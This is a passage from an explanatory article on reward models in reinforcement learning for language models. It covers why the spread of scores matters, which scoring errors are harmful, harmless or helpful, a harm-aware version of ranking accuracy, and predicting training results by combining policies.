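| Right order, nearly flat | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.0007 |
| Best two swapped, widely spread | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0.0356 |

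At first, the inaccurate scorer improves the policy about 50 times as fast as the accurate but flat one, and faster than the perfect one. With enough training, the other two overtake it, because the inaccurate scorer leads the policy to the second-best response. So the better choice depends partly on how long the developer plans to train.

Multiplying the flat scores by a constant would fix this example, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by each group's standard deviation. But that division also magnifies random differences between responses that should get nearly equal scores.

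The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the scorer. A scorer may clearly separate good answers from bad ones, yet give almost equal scores to everything a particular policy writes. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can therefore require different scorers. A benchmark that doesn't account for the policy can't identify the best scorer for every policy.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

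Shang and colleagues extend the argument by examining how each kind of scoring error affects a policy during training. Ranking accuracy counts every error as harmful, but in their analysis some errors are harmless and some speed up learning.

Some scoring errors have little effect on training. A response with a negative advantage, meaning that it scores below the policy's current average, generally becomes less likely, so it makes little difference whether a poor answer scores −0.5 or −0.9 when the average is 0.2. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, because the change in the logit is multiplied by the response's probability. This guarantee for rare responses weakens as training gets longer or the error gets larger, so a huge score for a rare bad answer can still do harm.

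The scoring errors that help training involve mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and many poor responses with a reward of −1 share the remaining 0.49. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.40 − 0.49 = −0.08. The logit of the best response rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011, and the logit of the mediocre response rises at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, about 40 times as fast. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the best response initially becomes less likely. Once the policy produces the mediocre response almost every time, its advantage is close to zero and learning nearly stops.

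If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best response has a positive advantage, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

Through the same mechanism, a scoring model can also do harm by wrongly giving a bad response a middling score. The policy can then take a long time to reach the best response, even if that response still scores higher.

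These proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. In the main proof, changing one response's logit also has no effect on the others. In a real model, the logits of similar responses tend to rise and fall together, so learning a mediocre answer may help the policy find a better one.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with prompts that imposed two rules, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each rule the response followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one rule was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit could learn that rule and ignore the other, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward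 failed, so withholding partial credit isn't always better.

### Accuracy that allows for harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used the theory to modify ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware version counts an example as correct if every worse response scores below the better response or below the policy's average score for that prompt. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt average 1.0. If a scorer gives the better test response 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, it has the order wrong, but the example still counts as correct because training would discourage both responses. If the worse response scored 1.4, the example would count as an error.

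Researchers have to recalculate the new measure for each policy, though sampling a few responses per prompt takes little compute compared with a training run. A scorer can also get 100% by rating all the worse test responses below the policy's average, even if it rates the better ones lower still.

To test whether harm-aware accuracy predicts training results, the team trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 scorers each, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. For most of the language models, harm-aware accuracy had a higher rank correlation with the improvement in true reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the scorer with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave an improvement closer to the best scorer's than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving less weight to examples with improbable responses didn't consistently help.

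The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 scorers, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to be statistically significant, so even the better measure is little help in choosing a scorer. The team saw similar trends with other prompts, with a different reward model as the standard, and with a GPT model as the judge.

In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues recommend testing a scorer the way the developer will use it, for example by measuring best-of-n results for a scorer meant for selection. For reinforcement learning, this requires the compute to train a policy. *PoEM* may avoid this by combining policies that developers have already trained on other scorers to predict the result of training on a new one.

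In one test, policies trained on five smaller Skywork scorers were combined to approximate a policy trained on Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scorer. The smaller scorers had RewardBench 2 results between 61 and 76. The combined policy recovered all of the target policy's gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the target than a second policy trained on the large scorer was. The smaller scorers were trained on the same preference data, and together they accounted for 87% of the variation in the large scorer's rewards for responses to the same prompt. Nine scorers from other developers accounted for only 55%, so combining policies works best when a developer already has policies trained on closely related scorers.
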